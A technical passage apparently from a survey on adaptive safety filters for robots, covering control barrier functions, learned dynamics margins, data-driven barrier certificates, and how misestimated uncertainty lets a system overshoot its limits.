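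That test uses a simulated robot that follows velocity commands exactly and has to reach a goal among obstacles. The success rates over 1,000 random layouts were:

| Used in training | Filter kept afterwards | Filter removed or never used |
|---|---|---|
| filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| neither | – | 51.4% |

An agent trained behind a filter without a penalty does worse on its own than one that never had a filter, because it has had no reason to learn to avoid obstacles. With the penalty, the filter adds less than one percentage point to the final success rate, which could be chance. The difference grows to four points when the robot's motion includes random disturbances during training. The filter more clearly helps during training, when it prevents violations and speeds up learning.

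Yang and colleagues also trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation. Without a filter, the real robot avoided obstacles it had been commanded to walk into, and it climbed stairs 30 centimetres high on which the ordinary policy stumbled. The method doesn't learn the dynamics. It uses a simplified model of the robot's motion and randomly varies the simulator so that the policy can cope with errors. The paper proves that, for a point that follows velocity commands, the continuous-time filter remains approximately safe when applied in small discrete steps. The proof doesn't cover a policy that runs without the filter, and a 7 per cent failure rate in a simple simulation is too high to justify removing it. If the robot's payload or friction changes after the filter is removed, there is no adaptive model to respond to the change.

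### What the filter costs in the long run

An agent need not lose anything by training behind the filter if the filter stays in place. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove this for what they call a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. Such a filter can output any safe action and no unsafe ones, so choosing the best proposal is the same problem as choosing the best safe action and has the same optimal value. An agent that comes within some distance of the optimum behind the filter is equally close to the best safe policy.

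The table above is consistent with this. As long as the filter remained in place, the agent trained without a penalty did practically as well as the agent trained with one. But the theorem does not cover how fast the agent learns, and it assumes that the learning algorithm converges, so aliasing can still slow or stall training.

A CBF filter is usually not perfect in this sense. For example, if the cart can change its command every tenth of a second and the push is known exactly, every command up to 1.7 is safe at x = 0.8, but the CBF filter with α = 2 permits only commands up to 0.1. The argument still holds with "permitted" in place of "safe", provided that the filter is fixed and always finds a permitted action. The agent can then do as well as the filter allows, and any remaining loss comes from the choice of α and the margin.

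Oh and colleagues tested the theorem on a small simulated car that drives to a goal or follows a circle in Safety Gymnasium, a set of robot tasks. One filter simulates a fallback manoeuvre before it accepts each action, and it had no safety violations over five random seeds. A second filter, which needs less computation because it uses a neural network's estimate of safety, had some violations but fewer than either unfiltered baseline. The filtered agents matched or exceeded the baselines' rewards in both tasks. The violation counts cover only the task policy's training, which took 100,000 to 150,000 steps, and exclude the 2 million steps for which the fallback policy had already trained in the simulator. Neither the filters nor the agents learn an explicit model of the dynamics.

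### When the filter changes during training

The proof assumes a fixed filter, but an adaptive filter changes, so the same proposed action can lead to different results in different episodes. Guarantees for learning in a fixed environment therefore no longer apply directly. RL-CBF limits the problem by keeping its GP fixed within each episode. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further by alternating between training the filter with the policy fixed and training the policy with the filter fixed.

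If the margin eventually settles, the agent trains behind an almost fixed filter, and the argument for permitted actions becomes a reasonable guide. RL-CBF's window of 1,000 readings may keep the margin from settling, because once the agent learns to stay in the middle of the safe set, readings from near the boundary drop out of the window and the margin there widens again.

The filter also reduces the variety of the data. An agent that explores at random would normally try many different commands, and modeling an uncertain motor requires that variety. But near the boundary, the filter changes every proposal above the limit to the same command. Random exploration therefore cannot replace the deliberate measurements described earlier.

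Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, replace the GP with a model that takes far less computation. They expand the state into a longer list z, which contains the original variables and a set of nonlinear functions of them, and fit a linear rule to recorded data:

z_{t+1} ≈ Az_t + Bu_t.

The name refers to Koopman operator theory, which describes nonlinear motion as linear motion in a larger space. If h is linear in z, the filter is a quadratic program even when the original dynamics are nonlinear. The margin ρ is a high quantile of the model's errors in predicting h on data held out from the fit, and the filter requires

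h(next) ≥ (1 − η)h(now) + ρ.

This margin is the same in every state. Even if the predictions are exact, the filter keeps h at or above ρ/η in the long run. For the cart with η = 0.2, a margin of 1 centimetre per step leaves 5 centimetres of track unused. Like the conformal margins described earlier, this margin relies on later trials resembling the recorded ones, which is doubtful while the agent is still learning.

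Kushwaha and Biron combine two of the remedies above by training the critic on executed actions and penalizing the actor for proposals that violate the filter's condition. In simulations of a cart that balances a pole, the agent had no violations and earned at least as much reward as an unfiltered one. On simulated running and walking robots with speed limits, the filter reduced violations in only some settings. The model's errors required large margins, and the filter often had to use slack, which voids the guarantee. Kushwaha and Biron point out that an engineer can compute ρ before training. A large value would be a reason to improve the model or choose a different barrier function first.

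## Computing a barrier certificate directly from trajectory data

Every filter so far started from a known h. But for a machine with limited brakes, such as the cart with mass, the right h depends on dynamics the engineer doesn't know.

Much of the work on this problem looks for a barrier certificate. The engineer chooses a set of starting states and a set of unsafe states. A barrier certificate is a function B that is at most some level b on the starting states and above b on the unsafe ones, and that some controller can always keep from rising. Under that controller, a system that starts with B at or below b never becomes unsafe. A filter can also use the function h = b − B. Wherever h is nonnegative, an action that keeps h from falling also satisfies the looser condition dh/dt + αh ≥ 0, which the filter can apply as usual.

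*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes indirect methods, which identify a model first, from direct methods, which compute the certificate from the data. An engineer using an indirect method has to bound the model's error, which is hard for nonlinear systems, while a direct method requires showing that a conclusion drawn from recorded behaviour also holds for unrecorded behaviour.

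### Learning a model, then searching for h

Jagtap and colleagues take the indirect route. They assume that g is known, learn f with GPs, and look for a B such that at every state in a chosen region some action u satisfies

∇B · (μ(x) + e + g(x)u) ≤ 0

for every error e in a box. The box has the same size everywhere, because they compute it from the largest σ in the region. The probability of safety is then at least the probability that the GP's error bound holds throughout the region.

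They write B as a weighted sum of chosen functions, such as polynomial terms, and allow only a finite list of actions. The search then alternates between two steps:

1. A solver finds weights that satisfy the conditions at a finite list of states.
2. A second query looks through the whole region for a state where this candidate fails. If it finds one, that state joins the list and the search returns to step 1. If no such state exists, the candidate is a certificate.

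This is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. It may run forever. If it stops without finding a certificate, it has ruled out only certificates of the chosen form.

The example is a simulated jet engine with two states and nine possible inputs between −2 and 2. With 35 readings, the GP's largest σ was 0.036, and the search found a quadratic B for errors of up to 0.05. Jagtap and colleagues report a safety probability of at least 98.39 per cent, which they obtained from a million random realisations because the norm and the information gain in their error formula are hard to compute.

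The 98 per cent figure is doubtful. The error limit of 0.05 is only 1.4 times the largest σ, so at the state where σ is largest, the error has about an 84 per cent probability under the GP of staying within the limit. The probability for the whole region can't be higher than that under the same GP. The figure could be correct if each realisation repeated the measurements on the true engine with new noise, but that calculation requires the true model.

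### Checking the conditions at sampled transitions

Scenario methods impose the barrier conditions at many sampled states and then extend them to the states in between. Nejati and co-authors did this for deterministic systems, and *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to systems with random noise and to controller design.

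With noise, B may rise by up to c per step on average. If B is nonnegative, at most 1 on the starting states and at least λ on the unsafe ones, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is at most (1 + cT)/λ. The engineer chooses an acceptable failure probability ρ, draws random states x_i, and observes several next states from each. The scenario program for a system without a control input is then

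minimise V over V, c ≥ 0, λ > 1 and the coefficients of B, subject to

- −B(x_i) ≤ V
- B(x_i) − 1 ≤ V if x_i is a starting state
- λ − B(x_i) ≤ V if x_i is unsafe
- (1 + cT)/ρ − λ ≤ V
- B̄(x_i) − B(x_i) − c + δ ≤ V

for every sample. Here B̄(x_i) is the average of B over the next states observed from x_i, and δ allows for the error in that average. If the smallest possible value V* is negative, all the conditions hold at the samples with room to spare.

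Let L be a Lipschitz constant for the left sides, as functions of the state. The system is safe for T steps with probability at least 1 − ρ if

V* + Lr ≤ 0

where r is a distance that shrinks as the number of samples grows. The theorem holds with a chosen confidence, which refers to the luck of the draw when sampling, whereas ρ refers to the noise during operation. The proof first shows that the states where some condition exceeds V* have a total probability of at most ε under the sampling distribution. The distance r is large enough for a ball of that radius around any state to have at least probability ε. Every state is therefore within r of one where the conditions hold with V*, and over that distance their left sides can rise by at most Lr.

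In one example, Salamati and colleagues check that three unheated rooms don't overheat. The rooms start at 17 to 18 degrees, their surroundings are at 10 degrees, and the unsafe range begins at 29 degrees. The method certifies that the rooms stay below 29 degrees for 15 minutes with a probability of at least 80 per cent. Since the rooms are cooling, the true probability is practically 100 per cent. A certificate computed from the true model gives only 87.5 per cent, so more of the shortfall comes from the quadratic form of B than from the missing model.

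The program used 6 million sampled states with 400 observations of each. Every observation covers five minutes, so collecting them one after another in real rooms would take about 23,000 years. A simulator can produce them quickly, but the certificate then applies to the simulator.

The result also depends on L, which Salamati and colleagues estimated from data as 1.5. Their theorem requires L to cover all the conditions, including −B(x_i) ≤ V, and the slope of their published B reaches 4.7 per degree when all three rooms are at 30 degrees. With V* = −0.46 and r = 0.26, the test passes for L = 1.5 but fails for L = 4.7, which makes the left side 0.77. If V* stayed the same, passing with L = 4.7 would require about 20 times as many samples.

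More samples don't always help. In another example, a controller has to keep a heated room within limits for 60 steps. The test passed for a safety probability of 80 per cent with 1.5 million samples, but failed for 90 per cent even with 3 million, when V* was still about 2.1. Further samples only add constraints, so they cannot lower V*, and removing δ would lower it by at most 2. Reaching 90 per cent would require a different form for B or for the controller.

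### What the samples cost

The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A grid with 20 points per dimension needs 20² = 400 points in two dimensions and 20⁶ = 64 million in six. If the machine could start from each grid point in turn and deliver 100 readings a second, the times would be:

| Dimensions | Grid points | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 4 seconds |
| 4 | 160,000 | 27 minutes |
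| 6 | 64 million | 7.4 days |
| 12 | 4.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 million years |

When the method also designs the controller, it samples actions as well as states, so a machine with four state variables and two action variables needs samples in six dimensions. A grid with 20 points per dimension is also coarse. If each dimension is 2 units wide, a point in six dimensions can be 0.12 units from the nearest sample, and halving this distance takes 64 times as many samples.

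Prior knowledge can replace many samples. Suppose the cart's controller allows for a push of 0.5, so that u = 2(1 − x) − 0.5. The engineer checks the discrete barrier condition h(next) − 0.8h(now) ≥ 0 for steps of a tenth of a second. With the true push of 0.3, the left side is 0.02 at every sample. An engineer who knows the cart's equation, and that the push changes by at most 0.5 per metre of track, can work out that the left side changes by at most 0.05 per metre. One sample then covers 40 centimetres in each direction. An engineer who knows only how fast each of the two terms can change must add the two rates, which gives a bound of 1.65 per metre, so one sample covers only 1.2 centimetres in each direction. The second engineer needs about 33 times as many samples in one dimension, and would need about a thousand times as many in two dimensions if the factor were similar in each.

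Estimating L from data requires more samples as the dimension grows. In *Formal Verification of Unknown Stochastic Systems via Non-parametric Estimation*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024) prove that their estimate of an upper bound on L converges at a rate of n^(−1/(3+d)), with n samples in d dimensions. At that rate, halving the error takes 64 times as much data in three dimensions and 512 times as much in six.

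### One trajectory instead of millions

Some methods need only a single recorded run because they assume much more about the form of the dynamics. They build on Willems' fundamental lemma, a result about linear systems. As Yu, Talebi and colleagues (2021) explain in *On Controllability and Persistency of Excitation in Data-Driven Control*, a finite number of recorded trajectories can generate all the others if the system is controllable and the recorded inputs are persistently exciting. Controllable means that the inputs can steer the system to any state, and persistently exciting means that the recorded inputs vary enough.

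In three steps of a tenth of a second each, the cart moves from 0 to 0.08 at a command of 0.5, then to 0.13 at a command of 0.2, then back to 0.12 at a command of −0.4. The engineer wants to know where a command of 0.1 would take it from x = 0.8. The weights −12.9, 20.2 and −6.3 add up to one and combine the three starting positions into 0.8 and the three commands into 0.1. Applying the same weights to the three end positions gives the correct answer, 0.84, without an estimate of the push.

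The weights are large because 0.8 is far from the recorded positions. An error of one millimetre in each end position could therefore shift the answer by 4 centimetres, which is as far as the cart moves in that step.

In *From a Single Trajectory to Safety Controller Synthesis*, Samari, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2024) extend the idea to discrete-time systems whose next state is a polynomial in the current state plus a linear term in the action. They replace the state in the weighting with a list of monomials, such as x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂, and let the weights depend on the state. The controller applies the same weighted combination of the recorded inputs, so the data also determine the next state. The certificate has the form B = xᵀPx. A sum-of-squares program, which proves that a polynomial is nonnegative by writing it as a sum of squares, searches for P and the weights together.

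Fifteen steps of trajectory data were enough to compute certificates for a simulated jet engine and for the chaotic Lorenz system, whereas Samari and colleagues report that scenario methods often need millions of trajectories. The certificates cover unlimited time, and their guarantees are not probabilistic.

This data efficiency depends on knowing which monomials can occur and measuring every state exactly. In the Lorenz recording, one state variable changed by only 0.024 in total, but the certificate covers a region 24 units wide in each direction. A sensor error of 0.02 would hide almost all of that variable's change. *Data-Driven Stochastic Control* (2025) notes that single-trajectory methods mostly assume disturbances with a known bound, and extends the approach to polynomial systems with random noise of any distribution.

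The method is also closer to learning a model than it sounds. Samari and colleagues require at least as many trajectory steps as monomials. With exactly that many, only one set of weights fits, so the engineer cannot choose the controller. With one extra step for each control input, and sufficiently varied inputs, the engineer can choose the controller freely but can also solve for the unknown coefficients of the dynamics exactly.

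The jet-engine result has two further weaknesses. The program places no limit on the input, and at (0, 2), a permitted starting state, the controller commands an input of about 2,000. The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the state stays inside the region where the program checked the conditions. At (0, 10), on the edge of that region, B is about 16,000, far below the starting level of 194,000, so the state could leave the region without B rising. The theorem assumes that the state stays inside, which the engineer would have to prove separately.

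Requiring that B never rises also rules out some useful functions. *Learning k-Inductive Control Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics Beyond Polynomials* (Wooding and Lavaei, 2024) uses k-inductive certificates, which may rise by a limited amount for up to k − 1 steps but must not rise over k steps as a whole. This makes a certificate easier to find. The method also needs only one trajectory, and the examples include a DC motor and a car whose dynamics are not polynomial.

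### Neural barrier functions from recorded data

A neural network can represent h when the state has too many dimensions for a grid or a sum-of-squares program. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, train one on a fixed set of recorded trajectories in which every state is labelled safe or unsafe. The training loss penalises values of h that are too low at safe states or too high at unsafe ones. It also penalises violations of the barrier condition on recorded transitions to safe states, and large changes in h from one step to the next.

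These penalties say nothing about states outside the recording. If all the cart's readings come from x below 0.6 and x above 1, the network can put the boundary anywhere in between. Tabbara and Sibai therefore add a conservative term, adapted from a method of reinforcement learning from recorded data. At each safe state it tries random actions, predicts with a learned dynamics model where they lead, and pushes down the highest values of h among the predicted states. The term is

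τ ln Σ exp(h(x′_v)/τ)

where x′_v is the predicted state after action v, and a small τ makes the expression approach the largest h. Other parts of the training hold h up at recorded safe states, so the term mainly lowers it at unfamiliar ones. The cart's filter would then tend to stop it soon after 0.6.

An earlier method by Castañeda and co-authors labels unfamiliar states as unsafe. Tabbara and Sibai compare their method with it in four simulated environments, including navigation from camera images. They report that theirs was better at avoiding both unsafe and unfamiliar states, with little effect on task performance.

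Neither the network nor its conservative term comes with a proof of safety. The term also relies on the dynamics model to predict the results of unrecorded actions, where the model has the least data. Some other methods use Lipschitz constants to prove their neural certificates correct, but they assume that the data cover the whole region in which the machine will operate, so they need as many samples as a grid does. The training data also have to include unsafe states, which is acceptable in a simulator but expensive on a real robot.

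### Using and updating the certificate

A certificate from a scenario program or a single trajectory proves that the one controller it comes with is safe. To correct another controller's actions, a filter needs to know how the action changes the barrier function h. Without a model, the engineer can let the other controller act while the certificate B is well below b and switch to the certified controller before B reaches b. The switching level has to allow for the largest possible rise in B during one time step. When it switches, the filter interrupts the task completely instead of making the smallest possible correction.

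An adaptive filter updates its margin at every time step, but none of these methods recomputes h that often. With a GP model, new data can shrink the error box, and the old certificate stays valid as long as the new box lies inside the old one. Enlarging the safe set requires a new search for a certificate. A scenario program takes minutes to solve, and readings from normal operation can't simply be added to it, because its theorem requires independent random samples. After the payload changes, a single-trajectory method needs only a short new recording, but the machine has no valid certificate during the recording.

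Dai and colleagues use a neural network to enlarge a cautious handmade h, which they update between episodes together with the dynamics model. They found that penalising only the wrong sign of h allows a useless solution in which h is zero everywhere, so their training also requires h to grow with the distance from the limits. Whatever the method, the machine may switch to a new h only at a state where the new h is nonnegative, since otherwise it would start outside the new safe set.

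For most adaptive filters, learning a model is the better choice, because the filter needs the model anyway and a nominal model greatly reduces the amount of data needed. A scenario program makes sense for checking a fixed controller in an accurate simulator with two or three states. The single-trajectory methods suit systems with known monomials and very precise sensors, though ordinary identification works well there too. Neural barrier functions are most useful when the state comes from camera images and nobody can write h by hand, provided the engineer can accept a filter without a proof.

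## What goes wrong when the uncertainty is misestimated

An adaptive filter with a valid h can still fail if its margin doesn't match the error in its model. For the cart, e = d − μ − m is the part of the true push d that the prediction μ and the margin m don't cover. The margin is too wide when e is negative and too narrow when e is positive.

Take the earlier model with μ = 0.2 and a margin of 0.15, and double or halve the margin. The true push is 0.3, α is 2, and the exact speed limit at x = 0.8 is 0.1. If μ and the margin are the same all along the track, the cart behaves as follows:

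| Margin | e | Speed limit at x = 0.8 | Where the cart stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.975 |
| 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.125 | 1.0125 |

The doubled margin uses up 10 centimetres of track and may require a reverse command that the motor can't deliver. It can also slow learning. A cart that takes readings as it drives partly corrects the problem, because each reading lowers σ where the cart stands. But if a planner avoids a passage because the margin there is wide, the cart never takes readings there and the margin stays wide. *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* (2024) describes the same effect in the tuning of machine settings, where a conservative error bound slows the growth of the region of settings known to be safe.

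The halved margin lets the cart cross the line, but only by 1.25 centimetres.

### How far a narrow margin lets the system go

Suppose the true barrier condition is short by at most e at every moment, so that

dh/dt + αh ≥ −e.

Let H = h + e/α. Since e/α is constant, H changes at the same rate as h, and αH = αh + e. The inequality becomes dH/dt + αH ≥ 0, which is the ordinary barrier condition for H. The exponential argument then gives

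h(x(t)) ≥ −e/α + (h(x(0)) + e/α) e^(−αt).

A system that starts in the safe set can therefore approach h = −e/α but never go below it. If the cart with the halved margin keeps driving forward from x = 0.8, it crosses the line after about 1.4 seconds and comes to rest at x = 1.0125.

The bound on the overshoot only requires e to be at least as large as the shortfall where h is zero or negative. A shortfall at x = 0.5 lets the cart approach the line faster, but the cart still doesn't cross if the margin is correct at the line. The model's accuracy therefore matters most near the boundary.

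This result is a case of input-to-state safety, which Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, define through a larger set. The safe set is input-to-state safe if, for disturbances up to some size, the system never leaves the set

h ≥ −γ(‖d‖)

where ‖d‖ is the largest size the disturbance reaches and γ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) describes it as a relation between the largest disturbance and how far a trajectory may stray. With a constant decay rate, γ is the largest shortfall divided by α.

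For a learned model, it makes sense to measure the disturbance by its effect on dh/dt, as Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2020) do in *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety*. For a robot near a wall, an error then counts only to the extent that it pushes the robot into the wall rather than along it. The error that remains after training determines the size of the enlarged set. They tested the idea on a Segway, in simulation and in an experiment.

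An engineer can also shrink the enlarged set by changing the controller. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) analyses a controller with the extra term L_g h/ε, which pushes the system away from the boundary. If a disturbance of size at most δ is added to the action, h stays above −εδ²/(4α). In the paper's two-state example with α = 1 and a disturbance of 3 sin t, this bound is −2.25 for ε = 1 and −0.225 for ε = 0.1. The smaller ε kept the trajectories in the safe set but pushed them so far inside that performance suffered. For the cart, the extra term is a fixed margin of 1/ε.

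Their remedy lets ε grow with h, which makes the margin large at the boundary and small far from it. They used this to design a cruise controller for a heavy truck.

### When the limit on the overshoot fails

The derivation assumes that the machine can carry out the filter's command. The earlier cart breaks this assumption because its motor can't reverse faster than 0.2 metres per second, so its overshoot has no limit. The theorem of Alan and colleagues also assumes that the action can take any value.

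The number e must also cover the shortfall beyond the boundary, where the error may grow. Suppose the floor gets steeper past x = 1, so that the push is 0.3 + c(x − 1). With the halved margin and c = 1, the cart stops at 1.025 instead of 1.0125. With c = 2 or more, it never stops, because the push grows at least as fast as the filter's correction.

Kolathaya and Ames give a more dramatic example:

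dx/dt = −x + x²u, safe while x is at most 2.

The controller u = 0 is safe without a disturbance. If a constant disturbance of 1 is added to the action and x starts at 2, however, x reaches infinity after 0.69 time units, because the factor x² multiplies the disturbance's effect. The controller u = −x² prevents this. Under a disturbance d, it keeps h above −d²/4, so x never exceeds 2.25 when d = 1.

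Their definition also limits the size of the disturbance. Some functions h level off outside the safe set, for instance at −1. Where h is flat, its gradient is zero, so the filter cannot use it to steer the system back toward the safe set. With α = 2, an h that levels off at −1 gives no guarantee once e reaches 2.

For barriers of higher relative degree, the formula changes. In the cart with mass, with α₁ = α₂ = 2, a shortfall of e in the acceleration lets h fall to −e/(α₁α₂), which is 0.6 centimetres below zero for a shortfall of 0.025 metres per second squared. An unmodelled error of w in the velocity equation lets h fall to −w(1/α₁ + 1/α₂), which is 2.5 centimetres below zero for an error of 0.025 metres per second. Both results hold only if the cart starts inside the slightly enlarged versions of h ≥ 0 and ψ₁ ≥ 0. The fast-moving robot from the first high-order example crossed the line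 by 6 centimetres with no model error.

### What makes a margin wrong

The engineer can't see e directly, because it contains the true residual. A log does contain the prediction error for each new reading before the model has learned from it. Dividing this error by √(σ² + s²), where s is the assumed noise, gives a standardised error, which should have a standard deviation of about 1 if the model is right. Its patterns help to tell the causes apart:

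| Cause | Usual effect on the margin | Pattern in the log |
|---|---|---|
| length scale too long | too narrow away from the data | large errors whenever the machine enters new ground |
| length scale too short | too wide | small errors on new ground |
| length scale refitted online | either | the margin jumps at places without new readings |
| norm limit too low | too narrow | narrow features that the interval misses |
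| positively correlated noise | too narrow | successive errors tend to have the same sign |
| raw differences of position | too wide | successive errors tend to alternate in sign |
| drift | too narrow if the push has grown | errors grow with the age of the data |
| inputs unlike the training data | wide for a GP with a short length scale, often narrow for a neural network | large errors far from any reading |

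A length scale that is too long makes σ small far from the data and can also reduce the multiplier β, so the error bound may be too narrow. Fiedler and colleagues prove that the bound still holds, unchanged, if the GP uses a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale shorter than the true one.

That proposition needs a correction, because the norm of a function generally rises when the kernel gets narrower, as it did for the bump in the earlier example. For each input dimension, the norm can grow by a factor equal to the square root of the ratio of the longer length scale to the shorter one. Halving the length scale can multiply the norm by 1.4 with one input and by 64 with twelve. An η chosen for the longer length scale has to rise by the same factor. Underestimating the length scale is still better than overestimating it, because a finite η exists.

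Refitting the length scale during operation can make the uncertainty estimate dangerously small. Suppose the cart first drives over a stretch where the push hardly varies. Fitting to these readings gives a long length scale, perhaps 2 metres. With the single reading of 0.3 at x = 0.5 and β = 2, the interval at x = 1 then ends at 0.55, instead of 1.01 with the old length scale of 0.2. If the true push there is 0.6, the cart stops about 2 centimetres past the line. Fiedler and colleagues point out that their theorem assumes a kernel given in advance, and they leave fitted hyperparameters as an open problem.

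*Mean Square Prediction Error of Misspecified Gaussian Process Models* (2018) bounds the mean square prediction error when the engineer knows only a set of possible kernels and a range for their hyperparameters. Because this error is an average, the bound doesn't replace a margin that has to hold on one particular floor.

Noise causes both overestimates and underestimates of the uncertainty. Capone and colleagues assume that noise is independent between readings. So do Lederer and colleagues, who also assume that the state is measured exactly. In practice, training data are often calculated from differences between measured positions, which violates both assumptions.

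Smoothing may make each noise value retain 90 per cent of the previous one, in which case 100 readings contain about as much information as six independent ones. For the cart standing at one spot, the GP reports σ = 0.005, but the actual error has a standard deviation of about 0.021, so an interval of plus or minus two reported standard deviations misses the true push about 63 per cent of the time. With raw differences, the GP overestimates the error instead. When the engineer averages 100 successive differences, all the position errors except the first and last cancel, so the true error is about a tenth of what the GP reports.

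Drift is dangerous for the cart only if the push grows. Suppose the model has settled at μ = 0.28 with a margin of 0.04, and the push then rises slowly from 0.3 to 0.4. The old readings keep the margin narrow, so e becomes 0.08 and the cart can go 4 centimetres over the line.

Taylor and colleagues list practical limits on learning, including the model's limited capacity, imperfect optimisation and covariate shift, where the machine meets inputs unlike its training data. An adaptive filter partly causes this shift, because each time it relaxes its limit, the machine enters states that it couldn't reach before.

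### Experiments with deliberately wrong settings

Fiedler and colleagues repeated the earlier test of their bound on 50 artificial functions, this time with wrong length scales. When the functions had a length scale of 0.5 and the GP used 0.2, the interval contained the whole function every time. With the two values swapped, the bound failed more often than promised for a sizeable minority of the functions:

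| Allowed failure rate | Functions that exceeded it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2 of 50 |
| 1% | 6 of 50 |
| 0.1% | 12 of 50 |
| 0.01% | 13 of 50 |

The multiplier β did not indicate the problem. At an allowed failure rate of 10 per cent, it averaged 3.88 with the wrong length scale and 4.20 in the harmless case.

These failures appeared only when the test functions were random combinations of certain basis functions. When Fiedler and colleagues used the usual method of adding up kernels, they found no function that broke the bound too often. A simulation study can therefore miss the problem because of how it generates its test functions.

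They also derive a more robust bound for a GP whose kernel differs from the true one by a known amount. The resulting interval contained every function in every trial, but it was about 95 wide on average, which would make the filter useless. For comparison, one of their example functions has a norm of 2, so with a kernel of height 1 its values must stay between -2 and 2.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* examines how such errors lead to unsafe actions. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues ran SafeOpt, a popular algorithm for safe Bayesian optimisation, on 100 artificial functions with a norm of 10. They ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times per function. They also ran LoSBO, their own Lipschitz-based variant, which uses the GP only to choose what to try next.

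| Basis for the interval | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| η = 2.5, too low | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| η = 10, correct | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| η = 20, too high | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

Here, a norm limit four times too low causes violations, and one twice too high stops most runs before they begin. Even the correct limit blocks almost a third of runs. The average of 4 per cent for β = 2 is not very reassuring, because an engineer usually has one machine, which may resemble the worst function.

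LoSBO's result depends on a good Lipschitz constant. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues computed it from the true function and added 10 per cent, which is impossible for a real machine because the true function is unknown. The violation rates also don't apply directly to a barrier filter, because they count whether each setting SafeOpt tries stays above the safety threshold, while a barrier filter whose margin is slightly too narrow overshoots by at most e/α.

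In a separate test with β fixed at 2, the interval failed to contain the whole function in 27 per cent of cases on average, though the rate varied greatly between functions. The readings came from the range 0 to 1, but the test covered −2 to 2, so many of these failures may have occurred where the GP had no data.

A length scale four times too long also led to unsafe runs, even though the norm limit was correct. The reported share of unsafe runs is 12.57 per cent overall, but 943 in 10,000 (9.43 per cent) for the worst function. These figures can't both be right, because an average can't exceed the worst case. A misplaced decimal point seems likely. A length scale five times too short reduced performance more than the overestimate did. Replacing a Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions, with a squared-exponential kernel of the same length scale made little difference to performance.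 The length scale is therefore the setting to test first.

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) ran SafeOpt with the correct norm but the wrong kernel width, and SafeOpt violated the safety requirement. The paper's own algorithm uses a conformal method to target a chosen violation rate instead of zero. In one experiment that rate was 30 per cent, which might be acceptable when searching for good settings but not when controlling a cart next to a wall.

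### Checking the margin

The check should begin with the noise, since the other steps depend on it. The engineer keeps the machine still or has it repeat the same motion, and checks whether successive errors tend to have the same sign. If they do, the engineer should raise the assumed noise level or give the model only readings that are far enough apart to be independent.

Coverage should be measured on averaged readings, because a single reading is a poor test of a narrow margin. With noise of 0.05 and a margin of 0.04, 42 per cent of readings fall outside the interval even if μ is exactly right. The average of 100 independent readings from about the same place has an error of only 0.005, so a miss suggests that the model is wrong. The model must not have been trained on these readings. For each block of averaged readings, the engineer should also record the average minus μ + m, which estimates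 e, and divide it by α to get the expected overshoot.

Splitting the results by region can reveal poor coverage that the overall figure hides, and splitting them by time can reveal drift. For example, if 5 per cent of the blocks come from near the boundary, where coverage is 70 per cent, and coverage is 99.5 per cent elsewhere, overall coverage is still 98 per cent. Each group needs enough data, because even 300 independent blocks without a miss show only that the miss rate is below 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Neighbouring blocks from the same run share their errors, so they don't count as independent.

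The engineer can repeat the test with wrong hyperparameters, without moving the machine, by replaying the log with the length scale multiplied by 4 and by 0.2, and with η divided by 4. If coverage drops sharply when the length scale is only slightly longer, the present value is too close to the point where coverage fails. A simulation can then show how often the filter becomes infeasible with the wider margins. It should use more than one method to generate its artificial residuals.

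It is useful to log how often the filter changes an action, by how much, and at what value of h, as well as how often its optimization problem has no solution. Frequent corrections far from the boundary suggest that the margin is too wide. Few corrections prove little, because a cautious controller may never have come near the boundary.

The filter needs a planned response for when coverage fails. A buffer is enough for small failures. If the filter treats x = 0.95 as the line when the real edge is at 1, it tolerates any e up to 0.1 for α = 2. Larger errors need an alarm and a backup action. Suppose the cart rests at 0.95 with an exact model, and the push suddenly rises from 0.3 to 0.45. The cart reaches the edge after 0.55 seconds, which at 100 readings a second leaves 55 readings to detect the error and respond. Full reverse at 0.5 metres per second still overcomes this push, but it would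 not overcome a push of 0.6, and the cart would then cross the edge even if the alarm worked.

The alarm also has to allow for noise. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* notes that a safe setting close to the threshold can produce a reading that looks unsafe, which might trigger a costly emergency stop. Its experiments use twice the noise limit to avoid these false alarms, which adds some conservatism. After a real alarm, the filter should return to the widest margin for which a safe action still exists, and narrow it again only after new readings pass the coverage test.

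## Judging trials on real robots

Replaying a log tests the margin but not how the filter, the sensors, the radio link and the motors work together. That requires running the robot. Such trials are short and expensive, and published ones differ widely in what they test. Five questions help in judging one:

- Did the model change during the run, between runs, or only beforehand?
- Did the margin come from data, or did the engineer choose it?
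- How many runs were there, all with the same settings?
- Would the robot have broken the limit without the filter?
- Did the researchers count violations, and if so, did they count time steps, whole runs or collisions?

### A learning filter in simulation

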